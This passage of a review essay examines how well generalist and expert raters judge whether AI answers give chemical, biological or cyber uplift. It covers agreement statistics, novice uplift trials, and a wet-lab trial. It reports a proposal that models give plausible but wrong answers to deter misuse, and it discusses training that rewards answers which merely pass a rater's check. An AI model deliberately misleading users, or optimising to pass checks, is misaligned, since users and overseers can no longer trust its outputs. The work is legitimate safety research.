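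Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Their evaluators were short of time, with three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens that would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. A generalist checking a chemistry answer lacks expertise, which more time may not make up for, as the results of outsiders who spent half an hour on GPQA questions suggest. It still seems reasonable to apply Wen and colleagues' result to generalists, because in both situations the rater can check only part of the answer and training rewards whatever gets past the check. For the same reason, an expert in a hurry may be no safer than a generalist.

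### Lending the rater a model

If generalists lack knowledge, a developer might give them access to a model that has it. The best evidence of how well this works comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices in the study tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, some with only the internet and others also with several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

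Ten people with little or no experience of biological experiments, whose degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the written tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did programming and long design tasks, each in only one condition. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most written questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

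Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times but still a large gain. The 5% accuracy with the internet alone also supports the GPQA result, because hours of searching helped people outside the field so little.

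Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. They scored 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on a test about handling human pathogens, and 27.7% against 22.2% on a virology test. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices because the experts were limited to 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model. Even experts scored low, partly because each question asked for every true statement in a list of four to ten.

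About 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, yet the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In molecular biology, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so the novices' checking seems to have removed many correct answers, though some novices may have asked poor questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, however, the novices using models scored 27.8% and the best single model 21.1%.

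The novices were also poor judges of their own success. When model-assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had only the internet. The models improved the novices' answers, but the novices still could not reliably tell which answers were right, which is most of a rater's job.

In one long virology exercise, the models made no clear difference. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2%, and those with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to having given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, although they also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If they are right, a well-chosen reference document may give a generalist rater much of the help a model would, without a verdict for the rater to adopt. Someone who knows the field would still have to choose the document.

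### Why help with a task is not help with rating

Participants in the novice study searched for answers to questions, and the researchers then checked those answers against a key. A rater judges an existing answer without a key, and the reward model is trained on that judgment as if it were correct.

Judging uplift also requires comparing what someone could do with an answer to what they could do without it. The participants did this roughly when they estimated how long a task would have taken them in the other condition, but a rater has to do it for a stranger. Zhang and colleagues could measure the gain in accuracy because they also had novices work without models. That work was done only on a screen, and testing whether such gains carry over to the bench takes a wet-laboratory trial. A rater who asks a model how widely known something is may be misled, because a model explains a rare technique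 as fluently as a common one.

A rater who relies on a model can also be misled by its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which raters checked factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the claims that the assistant had got wrong, even when they also saw its level of confidence. Raters who saw only search results, or a debate between two sides, did no worse than unaided raters on those claims, but they did no better on the others, possibly because they ignored the material.

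Raters who know less about a subject defer more readily to a language model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases in which a model had disagreed with them about whether part of a research report was relevant. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's answer significantly more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Opinions about relevance can reasonably differ, but on a question of fact a rater with less knowledge has even less basis for keeping their own answer.

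The damage depends on whether the helper makes the same mistakes as the assistant being trained. Suppose the assistant gets ten technical answers in a hundred wrong. A helper that is also wrong a tenth of the time, but on unrelated points, would miss about one of the ten. A helper built from the same model, or trained on much the same text, could miss nearly all of them. Raters would also agree with one another because they had used the same helper, and the developer might take their agreement as a sign of quality.

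Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. It also describes an alternative in which people and models label separately and the developer combines the labels. This keeps a generalist's label independent, but on a hard chemistry answer that label may add very little information.

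### From correctness to uplift

Raters who mistake a wrong homework answer for a correct one reward it. In dual-use rating, the same mistake leads them to mark a wrong procedure as dangerous, and the assistant learns to withhold material that could not have hurt anyone.

In the novice study, nearly 90% of the assisted novices gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers may deter a determined user better than refusals, which are easy to recognise and work around. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, makes the same suggestion in its summary. If developers adopted it, rating would become harder for generalists, because they would have to prefer convincing false procedures to convincing true ones, and they are least reliable at telling these apart.

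Most of these experiments concern whether an answer is correct, and none asked anyone to judge an answer's uplift. A rater who can't tell whether a procedure works can't tell how much it would help, so generalists who can't judge the correctness of hard technical answers will also fail to judge their uplift. Generalists who can judge correctness might still misjudge uplift, because they would also have to judge how complete the answer is and how much of it is already public.

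## How far experts and generalists agree on harm

Researchers can check a rater's verdict on a technical question against an answer key. Uplift has no answer key, so researchers usually ask whether raters agree with one another. Agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a key, since two experts can make the same mistake. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two raters label the same answer differently, either at least one is wrong or they mean different things by harm.

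### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose an expert and a generalist read the same 100 answers and mark those they think would give uplift. The expert marks 10 and the generalist marks 30, and they have 8 in common.

| | Expert: uplift | Expert: no uplift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist: uplift | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Generalist: no uplift | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 76 answers (8 + 68), which sounds respectable. But most of the answers are harmless, and two people who marked answers at random, at these rates, would also agree often. Both would mark the same answer 3% of the time (0.10 × 0.30) and both would pass it 63% of the time (0.90 × 0.70), which makes 66% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the raters achieved:

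$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} = 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate fair agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 substantial.

Only 8 of the generalist's 30 flags are right by the expert's standard. Training on the generalist's labels would teach the assistant to withhold 22 harmless answers along with 8 dangerous ones, and still let 2 dangerous ones through. Raw agreement does not show these errors, because a rater who never flagged anything would agree with the expert 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

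Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of answers that are dangerous. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers gave uplift, and the generalist still caught four in five of the dangerous answers and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raw agreement would hardly move, at 78%, but kappa would almost double to 0.56, even though the generalist was no better at the job. About three-quarters of the flags would be right. Safety researchers often fill their test sets with hazardous material, so their agreement figures probably overstate how well raters will do when most questions are harmless.

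Kappa can also be very low when raters agree on nearly everything, if almost every label is the same. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle dual-use prompts, uses Gwet's AC1 instead because most of its labels were expected to be "yes". Comparing agreement figures from two studies therefore requires checking the mix of labels in each.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of how safely AI models act as mental-health counsellors, two experts and a language model judged whether each of 100 conversations was harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of conversations, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

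Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to any number of raters. On an ordered scale, it can also count larger gaps between ratings as larger disagreements. Most of the studies below use it.

### Three experts to an answer

Li and colleagues needed reliable expert labels to test SciHazard's automated score. For each of 173 high-risk questions, three doctoral candidates in the matching field rated a model's answer. Each expert first checked the facts and wrote out the plan that the answer would support. The expert then gave the answer separate scores from 1 to 4 for executability and net-new risk, and finally a score from 1 to 5 for overall harm.

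Executability is how much of a workable plan the answer supplies. An answer scores 1 if nearly all the critical steps are missing and 4 if the plan is essentially complete. Net-new risk is how much the answer adds to public sources.

Each answer took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate and then went through two rounds of review at 0.62 hours each, for a total of 2.71 hours. The campaign took about 470 hours if the 1.47 hours cover all three experts together, or nearly 1,000 if each expert spent 1.47 hours.

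| Score | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | 1 to 4 | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 1 to 4 | 0.768 |
| Overall harm, as a single score | 1 to 5 | 0.568 |
| Composite, calculated from the separate scores | Formula | 0.832 |

Three raters with the right training each spent a long time on the same answer. They agreed well on whether it would work and how much of it was new, but only moderately on how harmful it was.

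The composite score's 0.832 probably overstates how far the experts agree. The formula multiplies the sum of the two scores by the question's severity grade, which a committee of language models had already set. If every expert's scores were multiplied by the same grade, part of the agreement comes from the formula. The figures for the separate scores are the better guide, though they may also be a little high, because an expert who expects two rounds of review may correct a label that a colleague would have disputed. Li and colleagues also pool all their subjects, which include law and economics as well as chemistry, biology and computer science, so agreement among chemists alone could be higher or lower.

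### Why a single score divided them

Li and colleagues argue that the experts weighed detail and severity differently, not that they lacked knowledge. One answer may give detailed steps towards something minor, while another describes something terrible without the parameters needed to make it work. An expert who must give one number has to decide, without guidance, how much each quality counts.

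Two experts could agree about each quality as well as Li and colleagues' experts did, but one might count executability double and the other net-new risk double. If the two qualities varied independently, the experts' overall scores would correlate at about 0.63, not far above the 0.568 that Li and colleagues found. The weights would matter much less if answers that are strong on one quality tend to be strong on the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the qualities, the overall scores would correlate at nearly 0.8.

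The explanation therefore works best if executability and net-new risk are unrelated, as Li and colleagues maintain. Their results cast some doubt on this, because among the 19 ordinary language models they tested, those with the highest average executability also tended to have the highest average net-new risk. These are averages from an automated grader, and the pattern may not hold for individual answers, but they suggest that differing weights are not the full explanation.

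Clearer rubrics are the obvious alternative. The separate scores had written definitions. For net-new risk, for example, an expert could ask whether someone would otherwise have needed a relevant degree and days of effort. But the five levels of overall harm had only names (negligible, minor, moderate, high and extremely high). Li and colleagues describe the overall score as "intuition-based", although the experts could refer to OpenAI's general safety guidelines. Experts may therefore have used different labels for the same degree of harm.

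The overall score may also have included more than the separate scores did. Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with answers of high and low consequence, but consequence is closer to the severity of the question than to either of the separate scores. Experts rating overall harm also had to judge severity, and could disagree about that while agreeing about everything else.

Studies on other subjects suggest that definitions matter at least as much as the number of scores. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 1,000 model responses to programming requests on a four-level scale. They first discussed the levels, extended the definitions and picked examples. They then labelled the responses separately and reached an alpha of 0.95. Their task was easier because the levels partly sorted responses by kind, such as refusals and answers with a warning. Most disagreements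 arose when someone overlooked a short warning in a long response, or when a harmless reply looked much like a refusal.

Rating separate dimensions of harm does not always improve agreement either. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harm to disabled people, four raters agreed less on separate dimensions of severity (alpha 0.43 to 0.56) than on overall harmfulness (0.632). They also differed in strictness, with median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Scientific experts vary in strictness too. In *FUSE* (2026), one of the three chemical and biological safety experts gave consistently lower sub-scores, though alpha was still about 0.8.

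On this evidence, vaguely described score levels probably caused a good part of the disagreement in SciHazard, and experts weighting the two qualities differently probably caused some of the rest. Li and colleagues could have separated these causes by adding an overall score with fully described levels. They are releasing the expert annotations, so other researchers can at least check whether each expert's overall score follows from their scores for the two qualities.

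The distinction between strictness and weighting matters for preference labels, which are overall judgements too. Comparing two answers removes differences in strictness, because a severe rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer, but raters may weigh the answers' qualities differently. If one answer is workable but well known and the other is new but incomplete, two experts can fully understand both and still choose differently.

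### Students, crowd workers and a model on the same videos

The SciHazard campaign had no generalists. In *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), three kinds of labeller judged the same 19,422 YouTube videos, which the researchers had picked out as possibly harmful. The labellers decided whether each video was harmful and, if so, which of six kinds of harm it involved, such as misinformation, harassment or physical danger.

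The experts were ten communication and digital media students, whom Jo and Wojcieszak trained in the categories before and during the work. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where they had good records. The model, GPT-4-Turbo, received still images from each video along with its title, description and transcript. The researchers treated the students' labels as correct.

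| Labeller | Source of the label | Agreement within the group | Videos called harmful | Match with the students (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | Usually one student | 0.88 (raw) | 77.8% | |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Majority of three runs | Alpha 0.78 | 54.0% | 0.70 |
| Crowd workers | Majority of three workers | Alpha 0.21 | 65.2% | 0.52 |

The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a labeller would rate a harmful video above a harmless one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the crowd workers' majority verdict scored close to that, so it was almost no help in predicting the students' labels. The crowd workers scored 0.88 on another of the paper's measures, which combines precision and recall, but a labeller with no skill would score at least 0.82, because the students judged 82% of the videos they labelled to be harmful.

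The students' 0.88 agreement with one another needs the same caution, because it is raw agreement on the videos that several students had labelled. If those videos had the same mix as the rest, two students would agree about 71% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be about 0.59. That is respectable, but no better than SciHazard's experts achieved with their single score.

MetaHarm provides little evidence about chemistry or security, because judging videos about gambling or celebrity gossip takes no technical knowledge, and the students' expertise consisted mostly of having learned the researchers' categories. Some of those categories are surprising. Online gameplay counts as an addictive harm, for example, but a sensible crowd worker might well call a video of someone playing a game harmless. The crowd workers also earned $2 for 25 videos and took a median of 18 minutes, or about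 44 seconds a video. Their poor results could come from haste, lack of training or reasonable disagreement, and the study cannot separate these causes. It does show that a majority vote does not fix the labels when individual raters barely agree.

Medicine is closer to the dual-use fields. In *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (2022), crowd workers and a domain expert graded the risk of medical questions and of chatbots' replies to them. The labellers generally agreed less about the replies than about the questions, and less on a fine scale than with only two options. The paper suggests that distinguishing between replies and between finer grades may take medical knowledge. This fits the earlier point that a rater who doesn't know the field can judge a topic but not uplift.

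*SafeTutors* (2026), a study of AI tutors that covers chemistry, shows a smaller decline. On single exchanges about chemistry, kappa was 0.83 for checking whether the content was valid in its subject, 0.75 for checking it against a type of risk, and 0.70 among crowd workers. The annotators had less training in the subject at each stage, but the tasks also became more subjective, so the decline cannot be attributed to expertise alone.

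### Nobody has compared both groups on hazardous answers

No published study seems to have compared generalists' and specialists' harm labels for the same answers on chemistry, biology or security. In security, where such a comparison would be easiest, researchers have used specialists or students, but not both on the same items.

For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected questions from a public forum for security professionals. Three cybersecurity experts on the research team separately reviewed 300 candidates and then discussed their disagreements. The researchers kept only requests that all three accepted. The final set has 150 requests, with 50 each labelled benign, ambiguous and high-risk.

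A specialist may notice a risk that a generalist misses. In one request, someone who says they are testing their own website asks how to imitate login attempts from many sources. The experts marked it high-risk and decided that an assistant should refuse, since the method would get round a limit on login attempts. A generalist might have accepted the stated purpose, and so might some security professionals. Keeping only the requests on which specialists agree unanimously makes a benchmark cleaner, but the final set then can't be used to measure how often they disagree.

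*OpenSafeIntent* used four computer science undergraduates as labellers. The researchers explained to them in person what a dual-use prompt was, and the students then checked, among other things, whether each such prompt had plausible good and bad uses. This judgement takes some imagination but little subject knowledge, and it doesn't depend on how a model replies. Neither study asked its human labellers to estimate how much an answer would help an attacker beyond what was already public.

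*CyberDualEval* (2026) offers one way to set up the missing comparison. It divides each of 430 tasks about software flaws into three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating that it exists, and turning it into an attack that achieves something, such as unauthorised access. A researcher could ask generalists and security professionals to sort the same answers into these stages. Generalists would have to read the code to do this well, because public repositories often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, and a rater who relied on those labels would misclassify some answers.

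### Experienced reviewers of dual-use research

Life scientists have argued about what counts as dangerous knowledge for much longer than AI companies have. They usually call research that others could misuse to cause serious harm "dual use research of concern". Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the dual-use label had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying research that might need extra scrutiny.

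Many biologists have never had to judge potential for harm. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, scientists who worked with dangerous infectious agents and some synthetic biologists were the most aware of the potential for misuse. In other areas, participants thought that awareness was low among their colleagues, students and even biosafety officers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that many earlier studies found relatively few practitioners were aware of the potential for destructive use. A biologist hired to rate answers can therefore judge whether a protocol works, but may never have thought about how a stranger might misuse it.

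Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, recruited 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 recent participants in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams build synthetic-biology projects. Each person assessed up to four real past projects from a packet of four to eight pages, and rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5 after working through questions adapted from a US government guide.

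This is the closest direct comparison of experts and non-experts on dual-use biology, though the students had some training in the field and everybody judged research projects, not a chatbot's answers. The main findings were:

| | Experienced reviewers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk rating (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Rating for a project to make psilocybin in bacteria | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| Precautions recommended per project, out of eight | 2.43 | 3.61 |

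The students were more alarmed, like the generalist in the invented example who flagged too much. Psilocybin is a hallucinogen that is illegal in many places, and Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed on whether making illicit drugs counts as dual-use, which a line in the instructions could settle. The students may also have reacted to the drug's name, as a rater who judges by topic would.

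The experts agreed with one another no more than the students did. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic-biology research that could be of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. Each project had only 8 to 11 experts, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups, but the spread among the experts is wide enough to matter regardless of how the students rated the projects.

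Greene and colleagues also found that two experts agreed about 60% of the time on whether a project needed each of the eight precautions. The experts recommended roughly 30% of the precautions, and two people recommending at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time. By the reasoning behind kappa, the experts did barely better than chance. They agreed more often about drastic measures, such as changing or stopping a project (81%), but largely because they seldom recommended them.

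Greene and colleagues say their study may exaggerate disagreement. They chose borderline projects, and they expect experts to agree more about obviously safe or dangerous ones. Their reviewers also worked alone and could not ask the researchers for more information, whereas real reviews usually involve a group. These limits make the study a better model of rating, because a rater usually works alone from a text and cannot question its author.

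The students rated each project before and after answering the government guide's questions, and their ratings did not shift, so a list of good questions was not enough to bring them closer to the experts. They were also as confident in their ratings as the experts were, so a developer could not have used the raters' confidence to tell which group to trust.

For the most disputed project, which used insects to spread a protective virus among crops, two of the eight experts who answered would have stopped the work. If that proportion holds among experts generally, a panel of three, the size Li and colleagues used, would include nobody with that view 42% of the time. Its unanimous label would then not reflect the quarter of experts who disagreed.

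## Expert ratings compared with measured uplift

The reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study disagreed so widely that they could not all have been right. To check a judgement of uplift, researchers need an outside measurement. They give some people a model and others only the ordinary internet, then compare how far each group gets. In some of these trials, experts grade the participants' written plans. In a few, the participants work in a laboratory and instruments measure whether they succeeded.

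### Three signals from one set of plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon with 527 participants. Most had taken at least one college course in the relevant science, but none had completed a degree in it. Each wrote a plan for a hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group had only a search engine, and another had an unreleased model from the start. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

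Two panels of experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Technical experts, such as chemists and reactor specialists, judged the science. Operational experts, with backgrounds in terrorism research, intelligence or policing, judged whether someone could carry out the plan without being stopped. Two experts from each panel scored every plan. If a pair's scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimated likelihood, an extra rater scored the plan, so each plan received four to six ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings, so a 4 and a 6 became a 5.

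The study looked for three signals in this material. The first needed no experts. It used one list of words typical of instructions, such as "procedure" and "steps", and another of scientific words, such as "gram" and "kelvin". A conversation counted as technical instruction if a single reply from the model contained a word from each list, so harmless text such as a bread recipe could also count. For the second signal, experts rated the model-assisted work on a four-point scale from far below expert level to beyond it. The third signal, material uplift, compared the scores of plans made with and without the model. The difference had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

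| Domain | Keyword method: technical instruction | Experts: expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 97.8% | 69% | No |
| Biological | 96.0% | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 96.0% | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 97.0% | 26% | No |

The keyword figure hardly changes between domains, so it can't be used to tell where the model helped. Gupta and colleagues used it only to check that the model was giving people instructions, and participants had spent hours asking the model technical questions. A generalist who judges an answer by its vocabulary and numbered steps relies on much the same features and would probably flag most of this material too.

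The expert ratings vary far more, but they don't track uplift either. Experts found expert-level instruction almost equally often in the chemical and radiological plans, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. This is probably because the rating doesn't compare the instruction with what people can find without the model. An explanation can be as good as an experienced teacher's and still be available in any library, so an expert who labels answers by their quality will mark some textbook information as dangerous. To label uplift, a developer has to ask how much the answer adds to public sources, as Li and colleagues did with their score for net-new risk.

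The researchers also used expert scores to measure material uplift, this time with a control group. Subtracting one group's average score from the other's removes the effect of an expert being too generous to every plan, but not the effect of a preference for fluent writing if the model made plans read better. The researchers had everyone write in the same first-person format and removed remarks that revealed use of the model, though some difference in polish may have remained.

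The model may still have helped in the three domains where Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift. They used the strict Bonferroni correction and required new and revised plans to pass separately. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient statistical corrections in safety studies because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In chemistry, the model improved the operational scores of revised plans by nearly enough to count as material uplift. The radiological result was only slightly above the threshold, and the paper describes it mainly as a gain in plans written from scratch.

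### Operational experts as outsiders to the science

Both panels also estimated the chance that each plan would work as far as delivery. The operational experts knew about security but usually not about microbiology or radiation, so on the science they were closer to generalists. The averages for model-assisted plans were:

| Domain | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% |
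| Biological | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 14% |

The operational experts gave higher estimates than the technical experts in every domain, and almost the same estimate for the chemical, biological and radiological plans. The technical experts thought the radiological plans were at least twice as likely to work as any others, and the radiological domain was the only one with material uplift. This is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing outsiders and specialists on the same hazardous material. The comparison is imperfect because the operational experts were thinking about police and border controls, which may vary less between domains than the science does. They may also have assumed that the science would work and left that question to the technical experts.

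Nobody can say which panel's estimates were more accurate. Gupta and colleagues compared them with how often real plots had succeeded, but no recorded biological or radiological plot had caused harm on the scale they were studying, so they used smaller incidents to set an upper bound, which was 4% for biology. The technical experts' average estimate of harm on that scale was 2.6% and the operational experts' was 19.6%, so whether the model passed depended on which panel's estimate the researchers used. They had decided to use the lower one. They acknowledge that such estimates are "projective rather than empirically grounded", and that this cannot change because nobody may carry out the plans.

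### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Researchers can measure success directly if the task is safe enough to perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of rebuilding a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff tested the samples with instruments without knowing which group each came from.

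Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

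So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Its results do count against very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safety study should be able to detect the smallest uplift that would be a concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. A fivefold increase lies well outside the interval.

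Trials on paper have often found more uplift than the laboratory trial did. Vaccaro and colleagues' review reports that in expert-graded planning trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it, and participants with Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high. Both models were available in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues also found a large gain in a study of novices doing computer-based tasks. The planning groups were small and did different work from the laboratory groups, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, people grading a text can reward what models do well, and they cannot see whether the author could carry out the plan.

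Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models came to think them less helpful, while those who had only the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Like the internet-only group, raters judge a model's help without having to use it.

### Forecasts of the same trial

A rater who assigns an uplift label is forecasting the result of an experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast what share of each group in this experiment would complete the core sequence.

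| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate predictions. With four successes out of 77, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%, but not 40%. The ranking of the forecasters is uncertain because only 17 virologists took part and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

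The virologists' forecasts for novices with and without a model were 10 points apart and the superforecasters' were 8 points apart, so the virologists expected only slightly more help from the models. Their additional error came from overestimating how well novices would do in either case, perhaps because people who have performed a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. A virologist rating answers could make the same mistake and assume that any reader could follow a correct protocol. The study is only indirect evidence about labels, because the forecasters were predicting the result of a whole trial, not rating particular answers.

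### Advice that looked right

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They challenged the seemingly obvious explanation that the models helped so little because participants lacked practical skill. They looked closely at a step that takes no manual skill, choosing DNA fragments from a supplied set and a method for joining them.

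Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many of them had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, and another four used the right fragments but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded. Practical success was therefore up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count of 56. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do at the practical work, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

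Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A generalist rater would probably have labelled those answers dangerous, though this is an inference, because nobody seems to have asked raters to label the transcripts. The answers gave quick, confident advice on laboratory work towards a virus and recommended particular materials. A cautious person without training in molecular biology would see these as signs of danger and could not tell that the fragments did not fit together.

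The participants' results suggest how hard such errors are to notice. They had weeks to work on the problem, half were studying biological sciences, and unlike raters, they needed the advice to be right. Yet nearly half of those who requested materials were still using the wrong fragments at their last attempt. Some of those choices may have been the participants' own mistakes, but a rater with a few minutes per answer would be unlikely to do better.

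An expert could have found the error by comparing the DNA sequences on a computer, which is about as close as biology comes to running code. Reading the advice would not have been enough. Even an expert reader cannot detect some errors. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In an early version of the set-up, a chatbot told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A rater could not have caught this without knowing which machine was in the room. In the final version, four of five volunteers with a model completed the task, as did three of five without one, but the groups were too small to show a difference.

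By an uplift standard, experts should label the wrong DNA advice harmless. But a reward model that cannot compare the sequences learns from that label only that experts approved a confident, specific answer about assembling DNA, and it may then approve a correct answer written in the same style. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so such correct answers are now more likely. Old labels would need checking against new models even if all of them had been accurate.

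Experts also disagree about what the trial implies. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent harm. Two biologists could agree that a written protocol is correct and complete but label it differently because one believes a novice would fail anyway and the other does not.

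### Whether annotation can measure uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that third-party annotation, in which outside raters judge a model's outputs, cannot measure uplift. As an example, they cite Google, which had experts judge how accurately its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They object that raters have limited knowledge and may be biased, that raters do not take part in the conversation or see how a user would adapt the answer, and that nobody compares the answer with what the user could have done without the model.

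A rater who searches public sources, as Li and colleagues' annotators did, can partly make that comparison. Predicting how someone would adapt an answer is harder, even for an expert, because help builds up over a conversation. Participants in the laboratory trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. A reply that looks harmless on its own may get one person past an obstacle but be useless to someone who doesn't know what to ask next.

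Trials are usually considered too slow and expensive to produce training labels. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organiser considers the shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than the money, since one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million. This is a fair point about testing a model twice a year, but a developer who needs labels for thousands of answers could not pay for a trial of each.

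A trial would not label individual answers, even with unlimited money. The 77 participants with access to models, at 23 prompts a day each, would have sent roughly 65,000 prompts over the eight weeks. The trial measured only a handful of outcomes across all those prompts, so it can show whether the models helped but not which replies did.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that human trials cannot keep up with new models, and propose to forecast uplift from benchmark scores:

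$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift ratio, each $BM$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past trials. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast crossed a set limit. So far they have little data for estimating the weights, because only five of the nine public evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' review have a ratio, and those five used different tasks. The forecast would also apply to a whole model, so it would not help a rater judge a single answer.

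Uplift trials can improve labels by showing where labels matter most. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon added training data to address the help the model had given, updated its content moderation and repeated the test. The revised model no longer crossed the thresholds. A developer could likewise assign its scarce experts to the domains and steps where people in a trial got further with the model's help.

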